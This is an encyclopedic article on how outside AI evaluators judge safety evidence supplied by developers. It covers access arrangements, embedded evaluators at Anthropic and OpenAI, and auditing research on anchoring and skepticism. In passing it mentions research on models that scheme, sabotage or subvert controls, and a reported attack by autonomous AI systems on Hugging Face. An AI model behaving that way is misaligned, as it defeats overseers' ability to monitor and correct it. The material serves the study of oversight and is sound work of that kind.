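# Evaluator skepticism toward developer-supplied safety evidence in frontier AI assessments

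## What outside evaluators receive from AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish evidence about how safe those models are, and a small group of outside organisations checks it. These evaluators usually depend on the developer for test results, internal documents, answers to questions and access to the model itself. Evaluator skepticism is their readiness to question that material and look for evidence against it.

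*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose AI model or system as frontier AI if it performs at least as well as the best ones did a year earlier. When a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases such a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it put in place. In a risk report, a newer kind of document, the developer states how much risk its models pose and argues for that conclusion. Evaluators who read a risk report see the developer's conclusion before forming their own. This can lead to what psychologists call anchoring, in which a conclusion or number seen first pulls later judgments toward it more than its value as evidence justifies.

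### Who the evaluators are and what they decide

METR, a nonprofit, measures how much work AI models can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research looks for deception, sabotage and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Apollo's *Scheming research* page lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for the July 2026 system card. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. In its reply to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It said they had received early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved before the final one) and the launch candidates.

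Much of outside evaluation is independent testing, in which evaluators run their own experiments to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, or tends to. OpenAI describes this testing as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. For GPT-5, the subjects included long stretches of autonomous work, deception, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking.

In a confirmatory review, the reviewer checks whether the developer's conclusion holds but runs no new tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a clear example. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR graded each claim in the argument on the information behind it, the rigor of the reasoning, and METR's agreement with it. METR had earlier measurements of Claude models, but it had not collected them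 for this purpose.

A reviewer can spot a weak inference in the developer's argument but is unlikely to notice a behavior that the developer's tests never brought out. Independent testers can find such a behavior, but they can test only the version of the model that the developer gives them. Large assessments combine review with testing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR evaluated the participating companies' most capable internal models and considered the results alongside what the companies told it about how they used and monitored AI.

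Outside evaluators provide an opinion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for instance, addresses whether catastrophic risk was low and whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The developer decides whether to release or keep using a model, and it often invites the evaluator without being legally required to.

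### The material, from statements to model access

Provenance means where a piece of evidence came from, who produced it and who has handled it since. The developer has handled nearly everything an evaluator sees, but has done much more to some of it than to the rest.

Of the evidence developers supply, plain statements are the hardest to check. Early in its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which METR expected to base its judgment. It then asked for more detail on several points, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report. Anthropic answered partly in writing and partly in calls. Outsiders have few ways to test an answer about whistleblowing, and METR could not publish the checklist responses for others to check.

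Summaries of test results contain more detail, but the developer decides what to count and how to describe it. Anthropic gave METR its full risk report, the evidence it had used to determine that Opus 4 fell below a capability threshold, and a draft critique of the report by one of its own internal teams. The critique is also developer-supplied evidence, although its writers were assigned to find fault. The public gets less, and Brundage and colleagues point out that published information rarely lets a reader work out the precise conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

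Evaluators can do the counting themselves when they receive raw logs, such as transcripts of test runs, training records and alerts from systems that monitor a model in use. The developer may still choose the sample, and METR received sample data from Anthropic's alignment assessments in 2025.

Model access lets the evaluator produce results without the developer handling them. Access may be limited to sending prompts and reading the replies, or it may extend to reading the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) or inspecting the model's internal computations. The evaluator usually still has to rely on the developer's assurance that the version supplied matches the version in use. Interviews with staff can reveal problems that are not in any document, but only if the evaluator has some say in who is interviewed.

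*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators commonly get days of access when they could use weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When time is short, evaluators are more likely to rely on the developer's own results, because designing, debugging and rerunning a new test takes longer than reading a summary.

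### Scales of assurance and access

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to express how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They rank audits partly by how far the auditor relies on the company's word:

- At AAL-1 auditors lean heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues place the best practice of early 2026 here and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
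- At AAL-2 auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- At AAL-3 and AAL-4 auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted. At AAL-4 they could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues judge that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet technically or organisationally feasible. On their scale, this means that even the best audit available when they wrote could not rule out that a developer had deceived its auditors about something important.

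Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to define it. AL1 is black-box access, in which the evaluator can query the model and read its output, with minimal information about how the company built it. AL2 provides substantial information and grey-box access, a limited view of internals such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. AL3 provides comprehensive information and white-box access, which lets the evaluator examine the model's internal activity in full and retrain it for testing. Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three phrases in the Code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes), but this is their own interpretation and they expect it to change.

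A higher access level does not necessarily make an evaluator less reliant on the developer. The extra information at AL2 and AL3 can include the company's internal test results and its account of its safeguards. Evaluators with this material can check far more, but they also read more of the developer's conclusions before reaching their own.

### The embedded arrangements of autumn 2026

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. It adds that many of these risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. One example is a recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on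 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Apollo Research's view, no test of a final version could have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

In September 2026, after details of that attack became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside the developer. These evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September by pledging employee-like access to OpenAI's internal systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that ten days later OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix what assessors find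 before they publish.

Anthropic's arrangement came first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the terms. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

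Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a large assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just information in listed categories. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR freely gave its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not supply the unredacted report and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public must therefore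 trust METR about the redacted evidence, and METR itself has to rely on Anthropic for records that METR did not make.

OpenAI announced its version on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It names four organisations, whose terms differ a good deal: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the conditions of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.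 Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI is shorter and narrower, lasting six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will see a handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected internal evaluations, many past transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides any request for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

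METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will analyze model internals mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz likens to contract work.

These terms fall short of Altman's pledge, and Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, raises further objections in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside the pre-approved list approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive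 conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz thinks the program plausibly satisfies a weaker commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to the access Amodei promised, but the company still controls how much of the supporting evidence anyone else can read.

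### Why financial auditing is the main comparison

Anthropic has compared its embedded team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits the team's placement inside the company better than its powers. A bank examiner answers to a regulator. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges prefers to judge METR by the independence rules for accountants and concludes that it falls short, because some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR has disclosed.

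A financial auditor's position resembles an AI evaluator's. The auditor gives an opinion on claims made by a company's managers, and bases it largely on ledgers, estimates and explanations that the same managers supply. The auditor often sees the managers' figure before working out what it should be. Researchers have spent decades studying how auditors handle this position, using experiments and the records of real audits, while embedded AI evaluation is only months old.

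Financial auditing is an imperfect comparison for AI evaluation. Auditors work to common standards, can ask a client's bank to confirm a balance directly, and in the United States answer to an oversight board. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Companies also pay their auditors, while Transluce accepts no payment for its OpenAI pilot beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace, and METR acknowledges receiving model access and tokens (units of model use) from the companies it works with. Auditing research on fees may therefore apply less directly to AI evaluators than research on how auditors judge figures supplied by someone else.

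## Theory: justified trust, anchoring and skepticism

AI evaluators cannot recheck everything a developer gives them, so they have to decide how far to trust it. Auditors make the same decision about a company's accounts, and auditing standards require them to exercise professional skepticism when they do. Researchers define that term in several ways, and the choice matters because, under some definitions, auditors count as more skeptical simply for doubting more.

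### Definitions of professional skepticism

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international audit rules. Its *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) gives the official definition of professional skepticism: an attitude that combines a questioning mind, alertness to signs of possible misstatement, and critical assessment of the evidence. A misstatement is a claim or figure that is materially wrong or misleading, whether by error or intent. This definition of skepticism doesn't specify how much questioning is enough. Glover and Prawitt's *Enhancing Auditor Professional Skepticism* (2013), which the six largest accounting networks commissioned, points out that reasonable auditors and regulators can therefore disagree about whether an audit met the requirement.

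In 2009 the accounting researcher Mark Nelson proposed defining auditors as skeptical when their judgments and decisions reflect a heightened assessment of the risk that a claim is wrong, given the information they have. In his model, an auditor's incentives, traits, knowledge and experience first affect the judgment, such as an estimate of how likely a misstatement is. They then affect whether the auditor acts on that judgment, for instance by demanding more evidence. An auditor can therefore make a skeptical judgment and still fail to act on it. Similarly, an AI evaluator might doubt a developer's account of its monitoring but leave it unchallenged because the access period is about to end.

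Nelson's definition is easy to use in experiments because researchers can ask for a risk rating and count requests for evidence. It also classifies any rise in doubt as skepticism, even when the doubted claim is correct.

In her 2010 scale, Kathy Hurtt treats skepticism largely as a stable personality trait. The scale's thirty questions cover six characteristics: a questioning mind, suspension of judgment, search for knowledge, interpersonal understanding, self-esteem and autonomy. Hurtt accepts that circumstances, as well as this trait, influence how skeptical an auditor is in a given audit.

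Nolder and Kadous (2018) object in *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory* that the scale's questions are too general. Someone who agrees that "learning is exciting" will not necessarily ask for another document before signing off on a particular estimate. Studies that used the scale to predict auditors' judgments have had mixed results.

More recent field evidence better supports trait skepticism as a predictor of what auditors do. Hardies, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Field-Based Evidence to Understand the Antecedents to Auditors' Skeptical Actions*, surveyed more than 600 auditors at six firms about one of their own audits. Trait skepticism was among the strongest predictors of skeptical action, along with the firm's professional orientation and the auditor's sense of accountability. Auditors' intentions to act skeptically depended most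 on social norms. However, the auditors reported their own actions, and people who see themselves as skeptical may describe their work that way.

Nolder and Kadous would replace the trait with two things that vary by situation. The first is mindset, a way of processing information. People in a deliberative mindset are still working out the best course of action, so they take in a wide range of information and consider both sides. People in an implemental mindset have chosen a course and want to complete it efficiently, so they concentrate on what is obviously relevant and tend to overlook the rest. An auditor who works down a checklist to confirm management's figure is in an implemental mindset.

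The other component is an attitude, which consists of beliefs and feelings about a particular claim or piece of evidence. Beliefs and feelings can conflict, as when an auditor believes the risk is low but still feels that something is wrong. Nolder and Kadous cite research suggesting that feelings then tend to guide behavior. They add that unease alone is a poor basis for action, because an auditor who cannot identify its cause may not know what to test next.

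This account leads to different measures of skepticism. Researchers can plant warning signs in a case file and count how many an auditor notices, or plant a contradiction that the auditor can find only by comparing two documents. They can also record whether the auditor goes first to the most reliable evidence or reads the file in order. These measures show whether the auditor has thought critically about the evidence, which a high risk rating does not. Nolder and Kadous do not address how much skepticism is ideal, though they accept that auditors can have too much.

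### Neutrality and presumptive doubt

Auditors also disagree about what to assume before examining the evidence. Some take a neutral stance, assuming neither honesty nor dishonesty and judging by what they find. Others adopt presumptive doubt, assuming some carelessness, incompetence or dishonesty until the evidence indicates otherwise.

American auditing rules are mostly neutral about management's honesty. *AS 1000*, a general standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of companies listed in the United States, bars auditors from assuming that management is either honest or dishonest. They must also insist on persuasive evidence and consider their own possible bias as well as management's. But there are exceptions to this neutrality, and Glover and Prawitt note that international standards require auditors to presume a significant risk of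 fraud in how a company records revenue, however trustworthy its managers have seemed in the past.

Nelson preferred presumptive doubt, partly because regulators usually mention skepticism when a failed audit lacked it. Nelson also acknowledged that auditors who doubt every claim collect more evidence and may spend effort where it does little good. Glover and Prawitt suggested a continuum instead. Auditors would first assess the risk of each claim, treat most claims neutrally, and move toward presumptive doubt when they find errors, signs of fraud or estimates that depend on complex judgment. Auditors at the presumptive doubt end would look for evidence against management's position. Complete trust is never acceptable on this continuum, and complete doubt calls for the methods of a fraud investigation.

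In *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014) tested whether neutrality or presumptive doubt better describes skeptical auditors. They surveyed 96 auditors from a large Dutch firm, using Hurtt's scale to represent neutrality and a reversed scale of interpersonal trust to represent presumptive doubt. Distrust predicted the auditors' skeptical judgments and decisions better than Hurtt's scale did, particularly where the client's controls were riskier. Quadackers and colleagues conclude that presumptive doubt is appropriate, because auditing standards call for more skepticism when risk is higher. The stronger link in risky settings gives that conclusion some support, but finding that distrustful people make more doubtful judgments is weak evidence that they doubt the right claims.

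The IAASB has revised its fraud standard to encourage somewhat more skepticism from auditors. The revised standard drops a reference to the auditor's past experience of managers' honesty, so that auditors approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes". It also drops a sentence that allowed auditors to accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. It applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

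IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) records sharp disagreement over that second deletion. Accounting firms feared that it would expand their responsibilities, while regulators wanted the board to remove the same idea from its general standard, where it remains for now. The board also refused to require a "suspicious mindset" because it thought this would blur the line between an ordinary audit and a forensic one. Auditors still have no duty to design tests for forged documents. AI evaluators have no comparable rule for deciding when to accept a developer's logs as genuine and complete.

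Another IAASB revision now requires auditors, when managers argue that their company can stay in business, to ask whether judgments that are reasonable individually together suggest bias. A developer's risk report can have the same weakness if every uncertain assumption in its safety argument favors the conclusion that risk is low.

### Telling better judgment from more doubt

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, can separate discrimination from general doubt. Discrimination is the ability to tell sound claims from unsound ones. Suppose an evaluator reviews a set of developer claims and flags those that seem unsound. A flag on an unsound claim is a hit, and a flag on a sound claim is a false alarm. The usual measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

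d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means the evaluator flags sound and unsound claims at the same rate. The formula assumes the evaluator's impressions of sound and unsound claims both follow normal curves with the same spread.

Suppose a training course in skepticism raises evaluators' hit rate from 60% to 75% but also raises their false-alarm rate from 20% to 35%. The course would look successful if judged by hit rate alone. The table compares these results with those of a course that improves only the hit rate.

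| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
| After a course that raises doubt | 75% | 35% | 1.06 |
| After a course that raises discrimination | 75% | 20% | 1.52 |

In the middle row, the evaluators flag claims on less suspicion than before but are no better at telling which claims are unsound. An experiment with only unsound claims could not reveal this, because it can produce only hits and misses. To measure discrimination, researchers need to include sound claims as well.

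Extra doubt can still be useful. Suppose evaluators review 100 claims, of which 20 are unsound. After a course that raises their doubt, they catch 15 of the unsound claims instead of 12, but wrongly flag 28 sound claims instead of 16. The change is worthwhile if missing an unsound claim does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm, which may well be true when the claim is that a model cannot help someone cause mass casualties. For evaluators with only a few days of access, however, each false alarm also takes time away from looking for real problems.

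### How much weight a developer's report deserves

A developer knows its model better than an outsider does, and ignoring its test results would make most assessments worse. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a developer's report should change an evaluator's initial estimate of the risk.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model exceeds a danger threshold. The developer tests the model and reports that it is below the threshold. From experience, the evaluator expects such a report 95% of the time when the model is below the threshold and 40% of the time when it is above. The 40% figure is the false-reassurance rate, which covers every way a dangerous model can receive a clean report, including deliberate concealment and tests that fail to bring out an ability.

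Out of 100 such models, 80 would be below the threshold, and the developer would report "below" for 76 of them. It would also report "below" for 8 of the 20 that exceed the threshold. So 8 of the 84 reassuring reports would be wrong:

P(above threshold, given the report) = (0.20 × 0.40) ÷ (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.08 ÷ 0.84 = 9.5%

If the developer's reports have a false-reassurance rate of 40%, an evaluator who lowers the estimated risk from 20% to 9.5% after reading the report shows no bias. Another evaluator, who assumes a rate of 10%, would arrive at 2.6% and understate the risk almost fourfold. The second evaluator does the arithmetic correctly but overestimates how reliable the developer's reports are.

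Evaluators rarely have good data on how often a developer reports "below" for a dangerous model, since they would need many past cases in which the truth eventually came out. An evaluator who considers rates of 10% and 40% equally likely should use the average, 25%, which gives a 6.2% probability that the model is dangerous. If the rate were 95%, the developer would report "below" equally often for safe and dangerous models, so the evaluator should keep the initial estimate of 20%.

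Under the original error rates, the developer would report "above" for 12 of the 20 dangerous models and only 4 of the 80 safe ones. This unfavorable report would therefore raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 75%. This is a reason to give an admission against the developer's interest much more weight than a reassurance from the same source.

A second test helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first test's. If an outside organisation runs its own test with the same error rates and also finds the model below the threshold, the probability falls from 9.5% to 4.2%. If the second result is certain to repeat the first, perhaps because the evaluator only recalculated a score from the developer's transcripts, the probability stays at 9.5%. If the second test has an even chance of copying the first result and is otherwise independent, the probability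 falls to 7.0%. Counting a confirmatory review, which runs no new tests, as a fully independent result would therefore exaggerate how much it adds.

### Why people stay close to a number they have seen

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. After a wheel of fortune produced a number, participants judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

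Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move in the right direction and stop too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described adjustment as a loop in which a person checks whether the current value seems plausible, moves further from the anchor if it does not, and checks again. Plausible values usually form a range, so the person stops at the edge nearest the anchor. For example, someone who thinks a model's success rate lies between 30% and 50% would stop near 50% after starting from a developer's figure of 80%, but near 30% after starting from 10%.

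Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, saw a gap in this explanation. People have no reason to adjust from an anchor that is already plausible, yet plausible anchors also affect estimates. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, suggested prices from $65,900 to $83,900 influenced estimates for a house listed at $74,900. The gap matters for AI evaluation because a developer's published figure is usually plausible too.

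Their alternative, selective accessibility, starts with people comparing the anchor to the true value. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, people imagine that it is about that long and recall facts that fit, such as the distance from the north to the south of the United States. When people then make their own estimate, those facts are still fresh in memory and push it toward the anchor. Similarly, an evaluator who begins by asking whether a developer's conclusion is right could first think of the evidence that supports it.

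Strack and Mussweiler tested how anchoring works on 32 students. Some judged whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others compared it with 25 metres. When the students then estimated its height, the high anchor produced much larger answers than the low one. When they estimated its width instead, the gap was far smaller. Across all the buildings and dimensions tested, the gap was 1.75 standard deviations when both questions concerned the same dimension and 0.24 when they concerned different ones. If the number alone had caused the effect, it should have affected both estimates equally. The students seem instead to have relied on what they had recalled about height, which helped little in judging width.

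Later studies have challenged both explanations of anchoring, selective accessibility and insufficient adjustment. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of that theory's main findings. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, regard selective accessibility as already falsified and tested insufficient adjustment. If people adjust step by step, those with less time should stay closer to the anchor, but this did not happen in four experiments with 898 participants.

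In the first of these experiments, participants estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints of about half or twice the true length. The average estimate was 1,567 kilometres higher after high hints than after low ones. A time limit of about two minutes did not significantly change this effect. Participants under the limit answered much faster but did not report feeling more rushed, which weakens the test somewhat. In two of the other experiments, the researchers used unusual answer formats and anchoring mostly disappeared, so those results are little help in judging the effect of time. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current adjustment model but still consider some form of adjustment the most promising explanation. They cite a price negotiation experiment in which participants recorded each step as they moved away from the anchor, and the steps became smaller and smaller.

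The anchoring effect is better established than its cause. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, reports an average of 0.825 standard deviations, which is large and remains large after correction for publication bias. The effects vary widely between studies, and they are smaller or absent for random numbers and for numbers that people merely happen to see. That pattern would make sense if people partly treat an anchor as a hint about the answer. A developer's figure is such a hint, so experiments that use random anchors, such as numbers from a wheel of fortune, may understate its influence and make that influence look less reasonable than it is.

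### The anchoring index and the rational share

Jacowitz and Kahneman developed a standard way to measure anchoring in 1995. One group, the calibration group, estimates a quantity without seeing any anchor. The researchers take a low and a high value from that group's answers, at the 15th and 85th percentiles, and show one of them to each of two further groups. The anchoring index is then:

anchoring index = (median with high anchor − median with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

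An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect on the medians, and an index of 1 means the medians moved as far apart as the anchors. In the wheel-of-fortune example, the index is 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36.

Suppose two groups of evaluators estimate the longest software task a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. One group sees a developer's figure of 4 hours and the other sees 12. Their median estimates are 6 and 9 hours, so the anchoring index is (9 − 6) ÷ (12 − 4) = 0.375.

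How much of this is bias depends on how informative the developer's figure is. Suppose each evaluator takes a weighted average of the developer's figure, with weight w, and their own independent estimate, with weight 1 − w. If the two groups are otherwise alike, changing the developer's figure by 8 hours changes the average estimate by 8w hours, so the index equals w. The bias is only the part of w that exceeds the justified weight.

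The justified weight depends on how accurate each estimate is. If both are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the developer's figure is:

w = (variance of the evaluator's errors) ÷ (variance of the evaluator's errors + variance of the developer's errors)

Variance measures how widely errors spread. If the developer's errors have three times the variance of the evaluator's, the justified weight w is 0.25, and two perfectly rational groups would end up 2 hours apart. The groups in the example are 3 hours apart, so the extra hour, or 0.125 of the index, is anchoring bias. If the two sources were equally accurate, the justified weight would be 0.5, and the same index of 0.375 would mean that the evaluators relied on the developer too little.

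When an anchor comes from a wheel of fortune, it deserves no weight, so the whole anchoring index is bias. Experiments in which auditors see a client's figure are harder to interpret, because the client may know something useful. To tell how much of the weight auditors give the figure is excessive, researchers must either control how informative it is or know how accurate such figures have been. Blind estimates, which evaluators record before seeing the developer's figure, help by showing how accurate the evaluators are without it.

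The index describes groups better than individuals. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 estimates and found that scores for how easily a person is anchored are unreliable. An organisation would therefore struggle to select staff who resist anchoring.

### What to infer from silence

Evaluators also have to interpret what a developer leaves out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a buyer should treat a seller's silence as bad news.

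Suppose developers score their models for safety from 1 to 10, where 10 is the safest and every score is equally common. Each developer can publish its score or stay silent. If all of them stay silent, readers can only assume the average, 5.5, so developers with scores of 6 or more would gain by publishing. Readers then know that the silent ones scored between 1 and 5, an average of 3, so those with a 4 or 5 publish as well. The average among the rest falls to 2, and those with a 3 publish. In the end, only developers with the lowest score have no reason to publish, and readers can assume that any silent developer has that score.

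The argument assumes that the developer has the result and that readers know it does. Readers must be able to verify what the developer publishes, so that a developer with a 2 cannot claim an 8. The argument also assumes that publishing costs nothing and that every developer wants to look as safe as possible. Readers must also draw the inference, which researchers have since tested in experiments.

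Several of these assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI. Outsiders often do not know which tests a company has run, so a company that reports no result may not have one. Publishing a result can also reveal methods to competitors or help someone misuse a model. Anthropic cited competitive concerns for redacting evidence from METR's October 2026 assessment, and a company with favorable evidence could have made the same redactions. An evaluator should still lower its estimate somewhat when a developer withholds a result, but assuming the worst would be a mistake if innocent reasons are common.

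Embedded evaluators can bring the situation closer to the one Grossman and Milgrom described if they are free to report a company's refusals, as Apollo Research and Transluce are at OpenAI. Readers then know that the company chose to withhold a specific piece of information or access, but they still have to judge whether its reason would apply equally to good news.

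## Experiments in which auditors saw the client's figure first

Auditors often test a client's figure by estimating it themselves and comparing the two, a method called an analytical procedure. To check gross profit, for example, an auditor might project this year's sales from past years, apply the usual profit margin, and investigate if the result is far from the client's figure. Most auditors already have the client's figure when they make their estimate.

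The client knows its own business, so an auditor who only wanted the most accurate estimate would be right to give the client's figure some weight. But an estimate that relies on that figure is a poor test of it. Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, call this circular reasoning. By that standard, the auditor should give the client's figure no weight until the estimate is finished. The same applies to an AI evaluator who estimates what a new model should score on a test in order to check the score in the system card.

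### Early experiments on anchoring in auditors

Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing*, asked whether auditors anchor when they judge probabilities. In their best-known question, auditors judged whether significant executive fraud occurred in more or fewer than 10 of every 1,000 companies that the largest accounting firms audited, then gave their own estimate. Other auditors answered the same question with 200 in place of 10. Collins, in *Heuristics in corporate decision making*, reports that estimates from the group shown 10 were about a third of those from the group shown 200. Bazerman, in *Judgment and Decision Making*, reports a ratio of about one half when he uses the exercise in class.

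Neither number came from a client or was based on evidence, so almost all of the gap is bias. Detecting fraud is part of an auditor's job, but these auditors evidently had no firm idea how common it was.

Kinney and Uecker (1982), in *Mitigating the Consequences of Anchoring in Auditor Judgments*, used audit tasks instead of general questions and tested audit seniors, who run much of the daily work on an audit. In an analytical review task, the seniors saw the book value (the amount in the client's records) and set the limits beyond which they would investigate it. In a sampling task, they judged from a sample of transactions whether a company's controls were working. Kinney and Uecker found signs of anchoring in both tasks and advised auditors to consider forming their expectations without looking at book values. The American accounting institute drew on the sampling results when it wrote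 its standard on audit sampling.

The anchor in the sampling task was harder to identify. Kinney and Uecker suggested that the seniors started from even odds, but they could also have started from an error rate in the case materials. Butler ran two experiments to separate these possibilities and found that experienced auditors instead anchored on their own expectation of a 5% to 10% risk, an "internal anchor" rather than a number someone had given them.

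*Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement* (Presutti, 1995) found that other information can weaken an anchor. Auditors from accounting firms and a government audit service estimated the error rate in a whole set of records from the rate in a sample. Those who also had the previous year's information were less confident that the sample rate was an acceptable guide, and they appeared to anchor on it less. AI evaluators have less information to draw on, because few earlier models resemble the one they are assessing, and how dangerous those models turned out to be is known in even fewer cases.

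### Estimates made beside the client's figure

Biggs and Wild (1985), in *An Investigation of Auditor Judgment in Analytical Review*, asked practising auditors for an expected value and for the range within which they would accept the client's figure without investigating. They showed the client's unaudited figure to only some of the auditors, and also varied the amount of audited information from earlier periods. Auditors who saw the unaudited figure gave estimates closer to it. The effect was smaller when they had more audited information, but Pike and colleagues, reviewing the same experiment, note that it did not disappear.

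In a second experiment, Biggs and Wild asked auditors to continue six series of numbers by intuition. The auditors were slightly more accurate on rising trends than on falling ones, and more accurate on straight-line and logarithmic patterns than on exponential ones, which they see less often in their work. An AI capability that has been doubling at regular intervals follows an exponential pattern, so an evaluator's projection of it could be badly wrong even if the developer's figure had no influence on it.

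Heintz and White (1989), in *Auditor Judgment in Analytical Review*, repeated the comparison with a different design and statistics. Practising auditors received either the previous year's audited figures alone or those figures plus nine months of unaudited figures from the current year. The unaudited figures again influenced their estimates, and the influence was greater when those figures reversed the earlier trend or fell from the previous year.

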